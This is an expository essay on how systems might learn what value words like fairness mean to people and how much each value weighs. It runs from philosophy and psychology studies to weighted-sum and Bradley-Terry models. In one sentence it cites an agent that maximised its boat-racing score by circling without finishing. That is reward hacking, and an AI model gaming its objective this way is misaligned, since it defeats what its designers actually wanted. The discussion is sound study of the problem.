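# How a system can learn what a value word means to a person or a community

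## Value words, what they mean and how much they matter

Value learning is the attempt to work out what people think is worth pursuing, based on what they choose and say, and to express it in a form that a computer system can use. People name these things with value words, such as fairness, respect, safety or comfort, when they explain a choice or object to someone else's. Value words seem like a convenient starting point for a system that has to act on people's behalf, but two people can use the same word and want different things.

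Ruth and Owen run a community garden that has had a bad summer. They have ten crates of vegetables for thirty members, and both say they want to share the crates fairly. Ruth means that most crates should go to the members who are short of food, some of whom hardly came all year. Owen means that most should go to the members who dug and watered, according to the hours in the garden's logbook. Both are sincere and care equally about fairness, but each would call the other's way of sharing the crates unfair.

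Ruth and Owen differ in how they ground the word. A value's grounding is its meaning in a given domain, expressed as an ordering of the options by how well each serves the value. Ruth ranks division by need first, while Owen ranks division by hours first. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) build their method on this idea in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a value as a bare label that acquires a specific meaning only in a particular domain, such as the choice of a driving route. They too use fairness to show that groundings can differ, since it may favour "balanced give & take" or "equal distribution of workload". The first is close to Owen's reading, and Ruth's would be a third grounding.

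Joan also sits on the garden's committee. She agrees with Ruth that a fair division goes by need. But to divide by need, the committee would have to ask members about their income, and Joan cares more about the members' privacy than about fairness. So she votes for the logbook, as Owen does, though for an unrelated reason. Joan and Ruth share a grounding but differ in their value weights, the numbers that represent how much each value counts for an agent (a person or a piece of software) when values conflict.

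Meaning and importance together produce what the literature calls a value-based preference: a preference between options that follows from how well each serves the agent's values. The grounding determines how well each option does on each value, the weights determine how much each of those results counts, and the outcome is an overall ordering of the options, the agent's value system. The preferred option need not be the one that does best on the most important value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues imagine a traveller who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability and has two routes to choose from. The road through the city is slightly quicker than the highway but burns far more fuel because of congestion. She takes the highway because the fuel saving outweighs the small loss of time, even though efficiency counts double. But "twice as important" depends on the units used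 to measure time and fuel, so a weight has no fixed meaning apart from its grounding.

All this assumes that people judge options by how far they promote each value. That does not describe well someone who thinks it wrong to ask a neighbour about her income, whatever the gain. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that their model may not match how people reach moral judgements, which some psychologists attribute mostly to quick intuition. They hypothesise only that the model can represent the outcomes of human deliberation precisely enough for an artificial agent to use, and they leave testing this in real-world settings to future work.

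### Values, preferences, instructions and norms

A designer who wants an AI system to do right by its user can aim at several targets, which are easy to confuse. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, the preferences a person would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and values.

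An instruction is the narrowest kind of guidance. A system that took "Hand out the crates by the logbook" literally would leave a crate to rot on the doorstep of a member who had moved away. Gabriel's examples are King Midas and an artificial agent that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by going round in circles without finishing the race.

A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour shows she prefers. Gabriel objects to using revealed preferences as a target for several reasons. Many different aims can explain the same behaviour. People choose things that harm them, and they have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt to deprivation. Someone who has gone without enough for years may ask for less than she needs, and a system that tracks only what she asks for would count her as content.

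Gabriel roughly defines values as facts about what is good or bad and about what kinds of things people ought to promote. Philosophers have long disputed whether such facts exist, but he thinks the dispute matters little here, since in practice a system can align only with somebody's beliefs about value. Value learning needs only those beliefs, so a grounding records what Owen takes fairness to be, not whether he is right. In this sense, a value is a standard that a person applies to options, and her preference between two options results from applying all her standards together. Knowing that Joan prefers the logbook is therefore not enough to know what she thinks is fair.

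The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) lists six features that all values share. One is that they transcend particular actions and situations, whereas norms usually concern specific ones. "Members who miss three work days get no crate" is a norm, though it may well express a value. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers, lists norms, along with goals and design features, among the ways researchers make an abstract value concrete in a context.

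Much alignment research does not distinguish these things. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and that 82% use preferences as a proxy for them. Typically, a language model writes two responses to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and researchers treat these choices as human values.

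The percentages call for some caution. Smart and colleagues gathered their sample by following citations to four influential papers. Three of those have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so the sample was likely to lean towards preferences. Their annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles, with a kappa of 0.47. The direction of the finding seems more reliable than the exact figures, especially since McKinlay and colleagues, who started from a database search instead, also saw researchers use values, goals and preferences interchangeably.

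In the garden case, if a system doesn't separate what a value word means from how much it matters, it will miss the difference between Owen and Joan, because a record of votes would show them as two identical entries.

### The commonest vocabulary

A system needs a list of value words to start from, and researchers most often borrow Schwartz's. It has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Self-direction and stimulation conflict with security, conformity and tradition, while power and achievement conflict with benevolence and universalism. Schwartz says people can pursue conflicting values, but not in a single act.

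The theory dates from 1992, and Schwartz (2012) reports that it had led to hundreds of studies within two decades. Most of the alignment papers that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed are also based on it. The reviewers attribute this to the theory's empirical support and easily implemented structure, and add that the field has hardly explored the alternatives.

Schwartz's theory helps explain importance, since it holds that people rank their values and that trade-offs among competing values guide what they do. It helps much less with grounding, because its ten values are deliberately broad and none is named fairness. If a questionnaire showed that Ruth and Owen both put universalism, which has to do with concern for the welfare of others, near the top, we still wouldn't know who gets the crates. Value sensitive design, an older tradition in technology design, avoids a fixed list and has the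 people concerned supply the values that matter in their own domain. These words fit better, but the designer still has to find out what each person means by them.

### Why a system needs both

Suppose the committee buys software to propose a division. The software correctly learns from a survey that Owen puts fairness first and privacy second, but its developers have taken fairness to mean distribution according to need. It therefore proposes to collect data on everyone's income and divide the crates accordingly, which goes against both of Owen's values. Better information about his priorities would not help, because the more weight the software gives to fairness, the more strongly it favors a division he considers unfair.

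Conversely, software with an exact definition of what Joan means by fairness and privacy, but no information about how much each matters to her, could identify which plan is fairer and which is more private but could not predict which she would choose.

A wrong explanation can also go unnoticed until circumstances change. Suppose the members who are short of food come forward on their own, so nobody has to ask about income. Joan now has no reason to oppose division by need and changes her vote, while Owen keeps his. Software that had attributed both votes to privacy would wrongly predict that Owen would switch too, and software that had attributed both to a belief in rewarding work would fail to predict Joan's change.

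In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make a broader version of this argument, that people and AI systems must share the concepts behind their words before anyone can attempt to align values. In one of their examples, an image classifier had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. In another, a young child and an adult have to divide some juice. The child believes that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both, so the two may find it hard to agree on a fair split.

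In the juice case, the child and the adult may both accept the rule of equal shares and still order the options differently, because they disagree about how much is in the glass. Ruth and Owen, in the garden case, can agree on every fact about hours and hunger and still disagree. Both cases show up as a difference in grounding, since a grounding is an ordering of options. A better grasp of volume would resolve the disagreement about the juice, but Ruth and Owen's might remain whatever else they learned.

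Rane and colleagues argue from examples and philosophy, and report no experiment. They also grant that people often lack a common notion of something like democracy, and get by because they share enough experience to talk through the difference. It seems hard to deny that a system must get the meanings right. It is less clear whether it must finish learning what value words mean before it starts learning how much they matter, and some of the methods below learn the two together.

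### Two kinds of question

One way to get at both unknowns is to ask people two different questions about the same pair of options. A value comparison is an answer to "which of these two options serves this value better?" An overall comparison is an answer to "which of these two options do you prefer, all things considered?" Put to the committee, the questions would give these answers:

| | Which plan is fairer? | Which plan is better for privacy? | Which plan do you prefer overall? |
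|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | by need | by hours | by need |
| Owen | by hours | by hours | by hours |
| Joan | by need | by hours | by hours |

A reader can distinguish Owen from Joan by the first column, but not by the last column alone. The first column also shows that Joan and Ruth mean the same thing by fairness and differ only in how much weight they give it.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses evidence in this form. Each agent has one set of comparisons for each value and a separate set of overall comparisons. Each answer favours one option or declares a tie, and the agents need not all judge the same pairs. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to whole courses of action. Each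 record holds a person's overall answer about a pair and one answer for each value.

Comparing is easier for people than scoring. According to the 2025 paper, earlier methods for combining a group's values needed every participant to give a numerical score for how well every possible decision serves every value. McKinlay and colleagues report from the literature that people struggle to state preferences in numbers, and to express values at all without concrete examples.

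Value comparisons are still the easier of the two to get wrong. They require a person to set aside everything except one value, and Schwartz observes that values rarely affect everyday decisions consciously. After deciding to vote for the logbook, Joan might talk herself into calling it the fairer plan too, and her row in the table would then look the same as Owen's.

The results also depend on who answers the questions. In the 2026 paper on individual agents, experts make the value comparisons on behalf of a society, and the individuals make only the overall choices. If the garden's expert sided with Ruth, Owen's own reading of fairness would appear nowhere in the data, and the software would have to fit his vote by wrongly giving fairness a low weight. In the two papers on societies, each person makes both the value comparisons and the overall choices. Those papers then fit a single grounding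 to everyone's answers, assuming that a society nearly agrees on what its value words mean, as people arguably do about some values in medicine. On this committee, a single grounding of fairness can match either Ruth and Joan's reading or Owen's, but not both.

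## How far a shared value word carries a shared meaning

Anyone who fits one grounding to a whole committee assumes that "fair" has one meaning there, which a system could find by collecting enough examples of people using the word. Philosophers argued about such assumptions long before these systems existed, mostly over words like "justice", "democracy" and "good". They disagree about whether two people in Ruth and Owen's position share a meaning that at least one of them misapplies, or mean different things by the word. Psychologists have since tried to measure how much people differ in what they mean by such words.

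### Words that people have reason to keep disputing

The philosopher Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a sport similar to skittles. The teams play continuously, without points or judges, and "the champions" are whoever plays the game best. One team relies mainly on speed, another on direction, and others on height or spin. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions and try to persuade the other supporters. Gallie argues that the supporters all have the same game in mind, because every team developed its style by imitating the same earlier side. They disagree about which features of that side's play mattered most.

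Gallie thinks that art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life work in roughly this way, and he sets seven conditions for calling a concept essentially contested. The word must credit somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity, and changing circumstances must be able to modify it unpredictably. People who use the word must also know that others contest their use and have some grasp of the others' criteria. These five conditions define the concept, but they would also fit a muddle in which people use one word for two things. So Gallie also requires that all the users accept the authority of a common exemplar, like the earlier side in the bowling game, and that their rivalry plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

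By "democracy", people may mainly mean the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of every citizen to reach political office, or citizens' continuous, active participation in political life. Gallie treats these as aspects of one achievement that people rank differently in importance. He even calls it confused to claim, as is common in the West, that democracy absolutely requires elections.

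Gallie finds only two readings of "social justice" in popular use. In the first, people of merit receive what they are due. In the second, people cooperate to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life and distribute the products so that everyone who cooperates can have such a life. Owen's view is close to the first. Ruth's goes somewhat further than the second, since she would give crates to members who hardly came. Gallie adds that both readings appear in any morality worthy of the name, and that parents teach both, sometimes encouraging a child to show her worth and sometimes to pitch in for the family. So a system may find two readings of the term in one person as well as on one committee.

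A contested word names one concept, but its general use is made up of the rival uses and the contest among them, so no amount of data would reveal the correct ordering of the options. A system could still learn each person's ordering, though Gallie gives a reason to expect even that to change. He says that someone's proper use of a contested word in one situation is no sure guide to her next use in another, which may be equally proper. People also change sides for good reasons. A wavering supporter who sees a brilliant display of fast bowling may be justified in going over to the fast team, while firmer supporters of other teams feel the force of the display but don't switch. Similarly, if Owen's answers about fairness change from one summer to the next, he may have heard a good argument.

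In Gallie's account, whether people disagree about a value's meaning or its importance also depends on the vocabulary used to describe the disagreement. The supporters in his example differ over what it means to play best because they give speed and direction different weights. Ruth and Owen are in the same position. They have different groundings of fairness if a designer lists it as a single value, but if she lists "meeting need" and "rewarding work" instead, they may agree completely about how well each plan does on each value and differ only in their value weights. Both descriptions are acceptable. The finer list lets the designer represent a difference in meaning as a difference in weights, but only if she already knows which parts to list.

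The distinction between a contested concept and a muddle seems to be the hardest part of the theory to apply. It rests largely on the exemplar, and Gallie admits that art has no single tradition behind it. For democracy, the exemplar is a long and vague history of revolts and reforms against inequality. If an exemplar can be that loose, it's hard to name a quarrel over a value word that would count as a muddle.

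In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguishes the concept of justice from rival conceptions of it. People with different conceptions can agree, he thought, that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, illustrated the difference between a concept and a conception with a father who tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to cases he never thought of, and he would admit he was wrong about one of his own examples if a child convinced him.

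On this view, a system would have to learn a thin concept that everyone shares and a separate conception for each person. The thin concept rules out dividing the crates by alphabetical order of surname, but it does not settle whether Ruth's plan or Owen's is fairer. If Owen is like Dworkin's father, a system that copies his present conception exactly may still fail him, because he asked for what is fair, not for what he thinks is fair today. To improve on his conception, a system would need a way to tell better conceptions from worse ones, which is what Ruth and Owen are arguing about.

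### Disagreeing without meaning the same thing

Ruth and Owen seem to disagree, and many philosophers have taken such disagreement as evidence that people share a meaning. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) begins with a famous example from R. M. Hare, which rests on an ugly stereotype of native peoples. A missionary arrives on an island of cannibals who also use "good" as their general word of praise. He applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while they apply it to people who collect many scalps. If the word meant whatever each side applies it to, both sides could be right in their own language and would have nothing to dispute. Hare thought that they plainly do disagree, and concluded that "good" means the same for both.

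Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made a similar argument about an imagined planet they called Moral Twin Earth. As Plunkett and Sundell summarise it, this planet is exactly like Earth except that a different natural property governs how people apply words such as "good" and "right". For example, people on Earth might call an act right when it does the most good overall, while people on the twin planet call it right when it respects certain duties. If the property that governs a word's use also fixes its meaning, travellers from the two planets would mean different things by "right" and only talk past each other. Horgan and Timmons think the travellers would really disagree about morality, and conclude that their moral words share a meaning.

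A value-learning system that looks for the features of the options that best predict when a person says "fair" works much like the theory that Horgan and Timmons attack. It would learn different functions from Ruth's answers and Owen's, just as it would for the two planets. Horgan and Timmons could reply that the system has learned what each of them believes to be fair but has missed the common question on which they disagree. A grounding needs only those beliefs, however, so Ruth's and Owen's groundings differ whether or not the word means the same to both.

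Plunkett and Sundell reject the inference that two people who disagree must mean the same thing by their words. They call a dispute canonical if what one speaker literally expresses conflicts with what the other literally expresses, as when one asserts a proposition that rules out the other's. They argue that a great many real disagreements are not canonical. Two people can use a word in different senses and, often without noticing, each press for their own way of using it. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how best to use a word in the context, carried on by using that word. Suppose the garden's rules tell the committee to share the harvest fairly. Ruth and Owen could mean different things by "fairly" and each speak truly, and they would still have plenty to argue about, because the committee's reading of the rule will determine where the crates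 go.

Plunkett and Sundell claim that this explanation is a strong candidate wherever people argue in value words, though it need not fit every such dispute. The fact that people disagree is therefore not enough to show that they mean the same thing by a word. If Plunkett and Sundell are right, a system may have to find a separate meaning for each speaker. It may also face the question of which meaning the group should adopt, which no record of past usage can settle.

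Someone who answers "which plan is fairer?" may be making a proposal as well as reporting how she uses the word. If Owen knows the software will act on his answer, he has a motive to answer as if he were certain of his reading, even if he half accepts Ruth's.

### What people give as examples of a value

An argument alone doesn't reveal whether the people in it share a meaning, so a designer needs evidence about how they apply the word to cases. One source is value instantiations, psychologists' term for the concrete situations and actions that people give as examples of a value. In large surveys, people in different countries rank their values in much the same way, and country of origin explains only 2–12% of the variation between individuals, yet many people are convinced that foreigners hold different values. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities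 in Human Value Instantiation*, suspected that the differences lie in what people take the values to involve. They cite earlier evidence that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but endorse gender equality less strongly. In most European countries, people who care more about equality in general also care more about gender equality, while in Turkey the relation is slightly negative.

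The first study had 630 participants, nearly all of them students, from one university city each in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Participants listed typical situations in which a value matters, along with the people involved and what those people do. Each participant did this for four of 23 values taken from Schwartz's longer list, which left roughly 25 to 45 people per value in each country.

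Few examples of a value were widely shared even within a country. Only seven were mentioned by at least half of the Brazilians who answered for that value, another seven by at least half of the British, and none by half of the Indians. For 12 of the 23 values, no example reached that level in any country. Only two examples differed by 50 percentage points or more between countries. Throwing rubbish in a bin was given as an example of protecting the environment by 62% of the Brazilians and 3% of the Indians, and art was given as an example of creativity by 57% of the British and 6% of the Indians. Both cases involve the Indian participants, who answered in English, mostly as a second language, and whose answers the researchers found hard to interpret.

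Most of the variation is between individuals, so a system would learn little about what a value word means to someone from their nationality. But a list of examples is weak evidence about meaning, because people leave out what they take for granted. British participants in earlier research often illustrated equality with the treatment of women and Black people, whereas the British students in this study mentioned neither group. The Indian students hardly mentioned saving water as a way to protect the environment, although they live in a region where people save water every day.

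Hanel and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 427 Brazilian and 250 British students worked from examples back to values. The researchers took 138 examples, mostly from the first study, and asked which of six values each one promotes. The options were the value the example had originally been given for and five others drawn at random from the researchers' list. They counted an example as correctly matched if significantly more people chose the original value than chose any other answer.

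| Where the example came from | Matched by Brazilian students | Matched by British students |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the UK | 34 of 46 | 45 of 46 |
| Both countries | 13 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Mainly Brazil | 37 of 57 | 37 of 56 |
| The researchers | 10 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| All examples | 94 of 138 | 110 of 137 |

In one of the successful matches, British students readily linked saving water to protecting the environment, though they had seldom thought of that example themselves. Hanel and colleagues conclude that people in the two countries have a similar abstract idea of each value but differ in which examples come to mind, much as people recognise a penguin as a bird but don't name it first when asked for an example.

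The evidence for this is weaker than the researchers suggest. On the British examples, the Brazilians made 34 matches and the British made 45. The researchers report that this gap is not statistically significant, but their test compares only the counts of successes and ignores the failures. As proportions, 74% and 98%, the results are too far apart for chance to be a likely explanation. The examples' foreign origin can't fully explain the gap, though, because the British matched the Brazilian examples about as often as the Brazilians did.

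The two groups gave strikingly different answers for five examples. 84% of the Brazilians linked "living your own life and not following the crowd" with self-discipline, while 83% of the British linked it with freedom. Brazilians linked travelling mostly with pleasure, and the British linked it mostly with freedom. Freedom and self-discipline conflict in Schwartz's theory, so a system that applied the British reading in Brazil would badly misjudge the values of people who live their own lives.

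A more basic limit is that the task measures only whether people know what a value is about. A person can match saving water to the environment, and not to loyalty or wealth, without judging which of two actions serves the environment better. Ruth and Owen would both match "sharing out the crates" to fairness, and the garden committee would get full marks and still be unable to agree on a plan. The study is good evidence that people share the topic of a value word, but it provides little evidence about whether they share a grounding.

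### How many versions of a concept there are

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the different versions of a concept that people hold. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each of them one target, either a common animal or a well-known politician. A participant given "finch" saw 36 pairs of other animals, each pair twice, and chose the animal in each pair that was more similar to a finch. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time.

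To estimate the number of versions from the answers, the researchers grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process. The model does not fix the number of groups in advance. It initially assumes that each new person joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with a probability proportional to a constant, here 1. This assumption favours a few large groups. The model then weighs it against how well a proposed grouping predicts the answers, allowing for inconsistency in each person's responses.

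Some versions would be missing from any sample, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula from ecology. If a naturalist's traps catch many species only once, many others have probably escaped altogether. The basic estimate is

S = S_obs + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where S_obs is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If 90 people fell into ten groups, four with a single member and two with a pair, the estimate would be about 14. The researchers used a refinement of this formula.

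People fell into 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Estimates for the whole population, made with methods from ecology, went up to about 50 groups. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and the number of groups was similar.

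These experiments don't show that there are ten or twenty kinds of fairness, because nobody in them judged a value word and people can judge similarity differently while meaning the same thing by a word. Two birdwatchers who always agree about which birds are finches could still differ on whether a finch is more like a salmon or a seal. Everybody uses "Richard Nixon" for the same man, so the groups found for politicians may reflect opinions of him more than meanings of his name. Marti and colleagues think their counts are too low because they asked few questions. They may have undercounted the ways people think about finches, but it doesn't follow that people use the word differently.

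The feature experiment comes closer to testing value words, though that wasn't its main purpose. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. Most agreed that Donald Trump is rich, but they split over whether he is interesting. Marti and colleagues concede that such splits could arise because people understand "interesting" differently, rather than because they have different concepts of Trump. That possibility complicates their study of concepts, but it would be the relevant finding for value learning, since people who apply "graceful" to different things have different groundings of it. Participants didn't split over every value word, however. Most agreed that Trump is not humble, and "humble" is as much a word of appraisal as "graceful".

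The participants' guesses about other people are probably the most important result for a system. Over most of the range of actual agreement, participants expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody did. Their guesses rose only when actual agreement was above roughly 80%. If people are as unaware of differences over value words, a system can't rely on them to point the differences out. Ruth would tell the software to share the crates fairly and not think that "fairly" needed explaining.

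### Whether people share the central cases

One reply is that people agree on the central cases of a value word and differ only at the margins, and there is decent evidence for this. Marti and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov, who found that people disagree more about whether something is a cup or a bowl when its shape is unusual, and they note that the pattern holds for other categories. The matching study by Hanel and colleagues also supports this view.

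*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, acknowledges dozens of interpretations of fairness, including equity, consistency, impartiality, honesty and reasonableness. It also cites researchers who doubt that people who speak different languages can understand the word in the same way. Still, it finds considerable agreement that non-discrimination and equality form the core of the concept, and it points out that human rights law and equality statutes rest on both.

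A shared core of this kind is useful. Ruth and Owen would both condemn a plan that gave every crate to the committee's friends, or one that refused a crate to a member because of her religion, and a system could learn this from either of them. But the core does not settle whether to divide the crates by need or by hours. Supporters of either plan can say it treats the members as equals, one by responding equally to their needs and the other by counting everyone's hours at the same rate. Leslie and colleagues say that equality and non-discrimination, like fairness, are open to many interpretations, so part of the agreement on the core may be agreement on words that people interpret differently.

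Ruth and Owen disagree about an ordinary case of fairness, since division by need and division by work are the two ordinary ways of being fair. Gallie's two readings of social justice differ in much the same way. Labov's unusual cups, by contrast, are marginal because they lack some features of an ordinary cup. Disputed cases will also make up a larger share of a system's work than of daily life, because a committee that already agrees has little reason to ask software for a plan.

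Agreement on the cases seen so far can also hide a difference in meaning. Rane and colleagues draw on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit", or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist observes would fit all three. Rane and colleagues conclude that a machine's competent use of a word doesn't show that it has the same concept people do.

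A system that learns from people faces the same problem, and with value words the alternative meanings are plausible. Suppose that the previous summer, the members who were short of food had also worked the most hours. Ruth and Owen would have ranked the plans the same way, and software trained on their answers would have learned a single meaning of fairness. The two meanings would have shown up only if Ruth and Owen had been asked about a member who was hungry and hadn't worked.

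## Writing meaning and importance as mathematics

To divide the crates or plan a journey, software needs meaning and importance in a form it can calculate with. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define both for single choices in the 2025 paper on societies. The 2026 paper on individual agents extends the definitions to sequences of actions. Both papers start from one value and a set of options.

### From an ordering to a score

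Suppose Ruth thinks it is fairest to divide by need, next fairest to divide by hours, and least fair to go by alphabetical order of surname. Mathematicians call such a ranking a weak order. For every pair of options, it must either place one above the other or tie them. It must also be consistent, meaning that if plan A is at least as fair as plan B, and B is at least as fair as C, then A is at least as fair as C.

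An alignment function turns the ranking into numbers. It gives every option e a score A_v(e) for the value v, such that

e ≼_v e′ if and only if A_v(e) ≤ A_v(e′)

where e ≼_v e′ means that e′ serves v at least as well as e does. Scores of 1, 0.4 and 0 would represent Ruth's ranking, and so would 1, 0.9 and 0, because the ranking contains no information about the gaps.

With several values, the grounding is a list of these functions, G = (A_1, …, A_m), so each option has one score per value. An agent's value system is another weak order over the same options, which depends on these scores. In principle any function could combine the scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a weighted sum, which for an agent j is

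A_j(e) = w_1 A_1(e) + w_2 A_2(e) + … + w_m A_m(e)

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Making them add up to 1 is mostly a convenience, since weights of 2 and 1 order the options exactly as 2/3 and 1/3 do. The two conditions together exclude people who want less of some value and people who care about none of the values on the list.

### Two travellers and two routes

Lena and Sam have to choose between two routes, and they agree on how well each route serves three values:

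| | Speed | Cheapness | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Route Q | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Lena's weights are 0.7 for speed, 0.1 for cheapness and 0.2 for comfort. Her total is 0.63 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.76 for route P and 0.28 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.48 for route Q, so she takes P. Sam's weights, in the same order, are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. His total is 0.38 for P and 0.74 for Q, so he takes Q.

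A single choice reveals little about a person's weights. P's total minus Q's is 0.5 times the weight on speed, minus 0.5 times the weight on cheapness, minus 0.1 times the weight on comfort. Anyone who chooses P must therefore weight speed by more than the weight on cheapness plus a fifth of the weight on comfort, but many sets of weights meet that condition.

The effect of the weights also depends on the gaps between scores. If a designer divides all the speed scores by ten, P is still the faster route, but Q now scores higher under Lena's weights, by 0.228 to 0.193. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that every set of weights will still produce the same ordering if a designer adds a constant to every score for one value, or multiplies all the scores for all the values by the same positive number. The zero point can therefore differ from value to value, as long as all the scores use a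 common unit.

The gaps can even determine whether any weights fit a person. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show this with an abstract example that also works with routes. A fast route scores 1 on speed and 0 on cheapness, a cheap route scores 0 and 1, and a middling route lies between them on both values. A traveller likes the fast route best, the cheap one next and the middling one least. If the middling route scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on cheapness reproduce her preferences, with totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3.

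Now suppose that the middling route scores 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on cheapness. The ranking of the routes on each value is the same as before, but no weights reproduce the traveller's preferences. Speed must have more weight than cheapness for the fast route to come out above the cheap one, but less for the cheap route to come out above the middling one. A system that learned the rankings correctly and then filled in the scores arbitrarily could wrongly conclude that her preferences don't fit her values. A ranking is enough to say what a value word means to someone, but weighing that value against others also requires the sizes of the gaps between scores.

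### From scores to probabilities

People given the same choice twice don't always answer the same way. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, allows for this by turning the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(e over e′) = exp(A(e)) / (exp(A(e)) + exp(A(e′))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A(e) − A(e′))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as e's score increases relative to the other score. The formula works for comparisons on a single value if A is the alignment function for that value, and for overall comparisons if A is the weighted sum.

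Lena's gap of 0.28 gives a probability of about 0.57 that she takes P, and Sam's gap of 0.36 gives about 0.59 that he takes Q. These probabilities are low for people with such lopsided weights because scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, which caps the probability at about 0.73. If all the scores were ten times as large, Lena's gap would be 2.8 and her probability about 0.94, but her ranking of the routes would be the same. The overall scale of the scores therefore represents how reliably a person follows their own ranking.

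The gap can also be calculated from the choices, since it equals the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If Lena takes P 57% of the time, the gap must be about 0.28, but the totals could be 0.76 and 0.48 or 10.76 and 10.48, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, solves this by fixing the score of "no change" at zero. A chain of comparisons must also connect all the options. If nobody compares a city route with a country route, directly or through other routes, adding a constant to all the city scores would fit the observed choices equally well.

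The two papers by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the formula differently. The 2025 paper considers only whether the probability is above, below, or exactly one half. In the 2026 paper, an expert's answer of 0.57 to a value comparison measures how much better one option serves the value, and is not a probability. Such graded answers determine how far apart the options are, but they require more from the expert than choosing the better option.

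### Choices that unfold over time

A journey consists of many choices, and what a driver does at one junction affects what she can do at the next. A Markov decision process describes such a problem as a set of states and actions, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. Its reward function gives a number for each action in each state, and the agent tries to maximize the total reward.

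Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues replace the single reward with a vector that has one component for each value, and call the result a Markov value decision process. In their road network example, the states are road segments and an action is the choice of the next segment. The reward for efficiency is negative travel time, and the reward for sustainability is negative fuel consumption. The same action can have different rewards in different states. In another example, a firefighter acts on two values, professionalism and proximity (saving as many lives as possible). Evacuating people serves proximity well, but it may serve professionalism badly if the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building.

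To score a whole course of action on one value, the researchers add up the rewards along the way. Suppose route P has two legs, with rewards of (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.3) for speed, cheapness and comfort. These add up to P's scores in the table. Lena gets 0.76 whether she weights those scores or weights each leg separately and adds the results (0.40 + 0.36). Much of the weighted sum's appeal is that it therefore turns the vector into one ordinary reward for each agent, R_j(s, a) = w_1 R_1(s, a) + … + w_m R_m(s, a), so standard planning methods apply.

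Adding up rewards works better for fuel than for fairness, because whether it is fair to give the tenth crate to a particular member depends on who received the other nine. The model can handle this only if the state records the crates already given out, which makes the number of states grow quickly.

### Opening up a value

An alignment function gives Ruth's score for a plan without showing what produced it. Osman and d’Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, instead represent a value as a taxonomy. An abstract word such as "fairness" is at the top, narrower ideas branch off below it, and the branches end in properties that a computer can check. The taxonomy is a directed acyclic graph rather than a strict tree, because one idea can belong under two others, as equal treatment does under both social justice and equality. Each node can also have a number for its importance.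 In their examples the numbers run from −1 to 1, and a negative number means that someone opposes the value. The weighted sum of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues does not allow negative weights.

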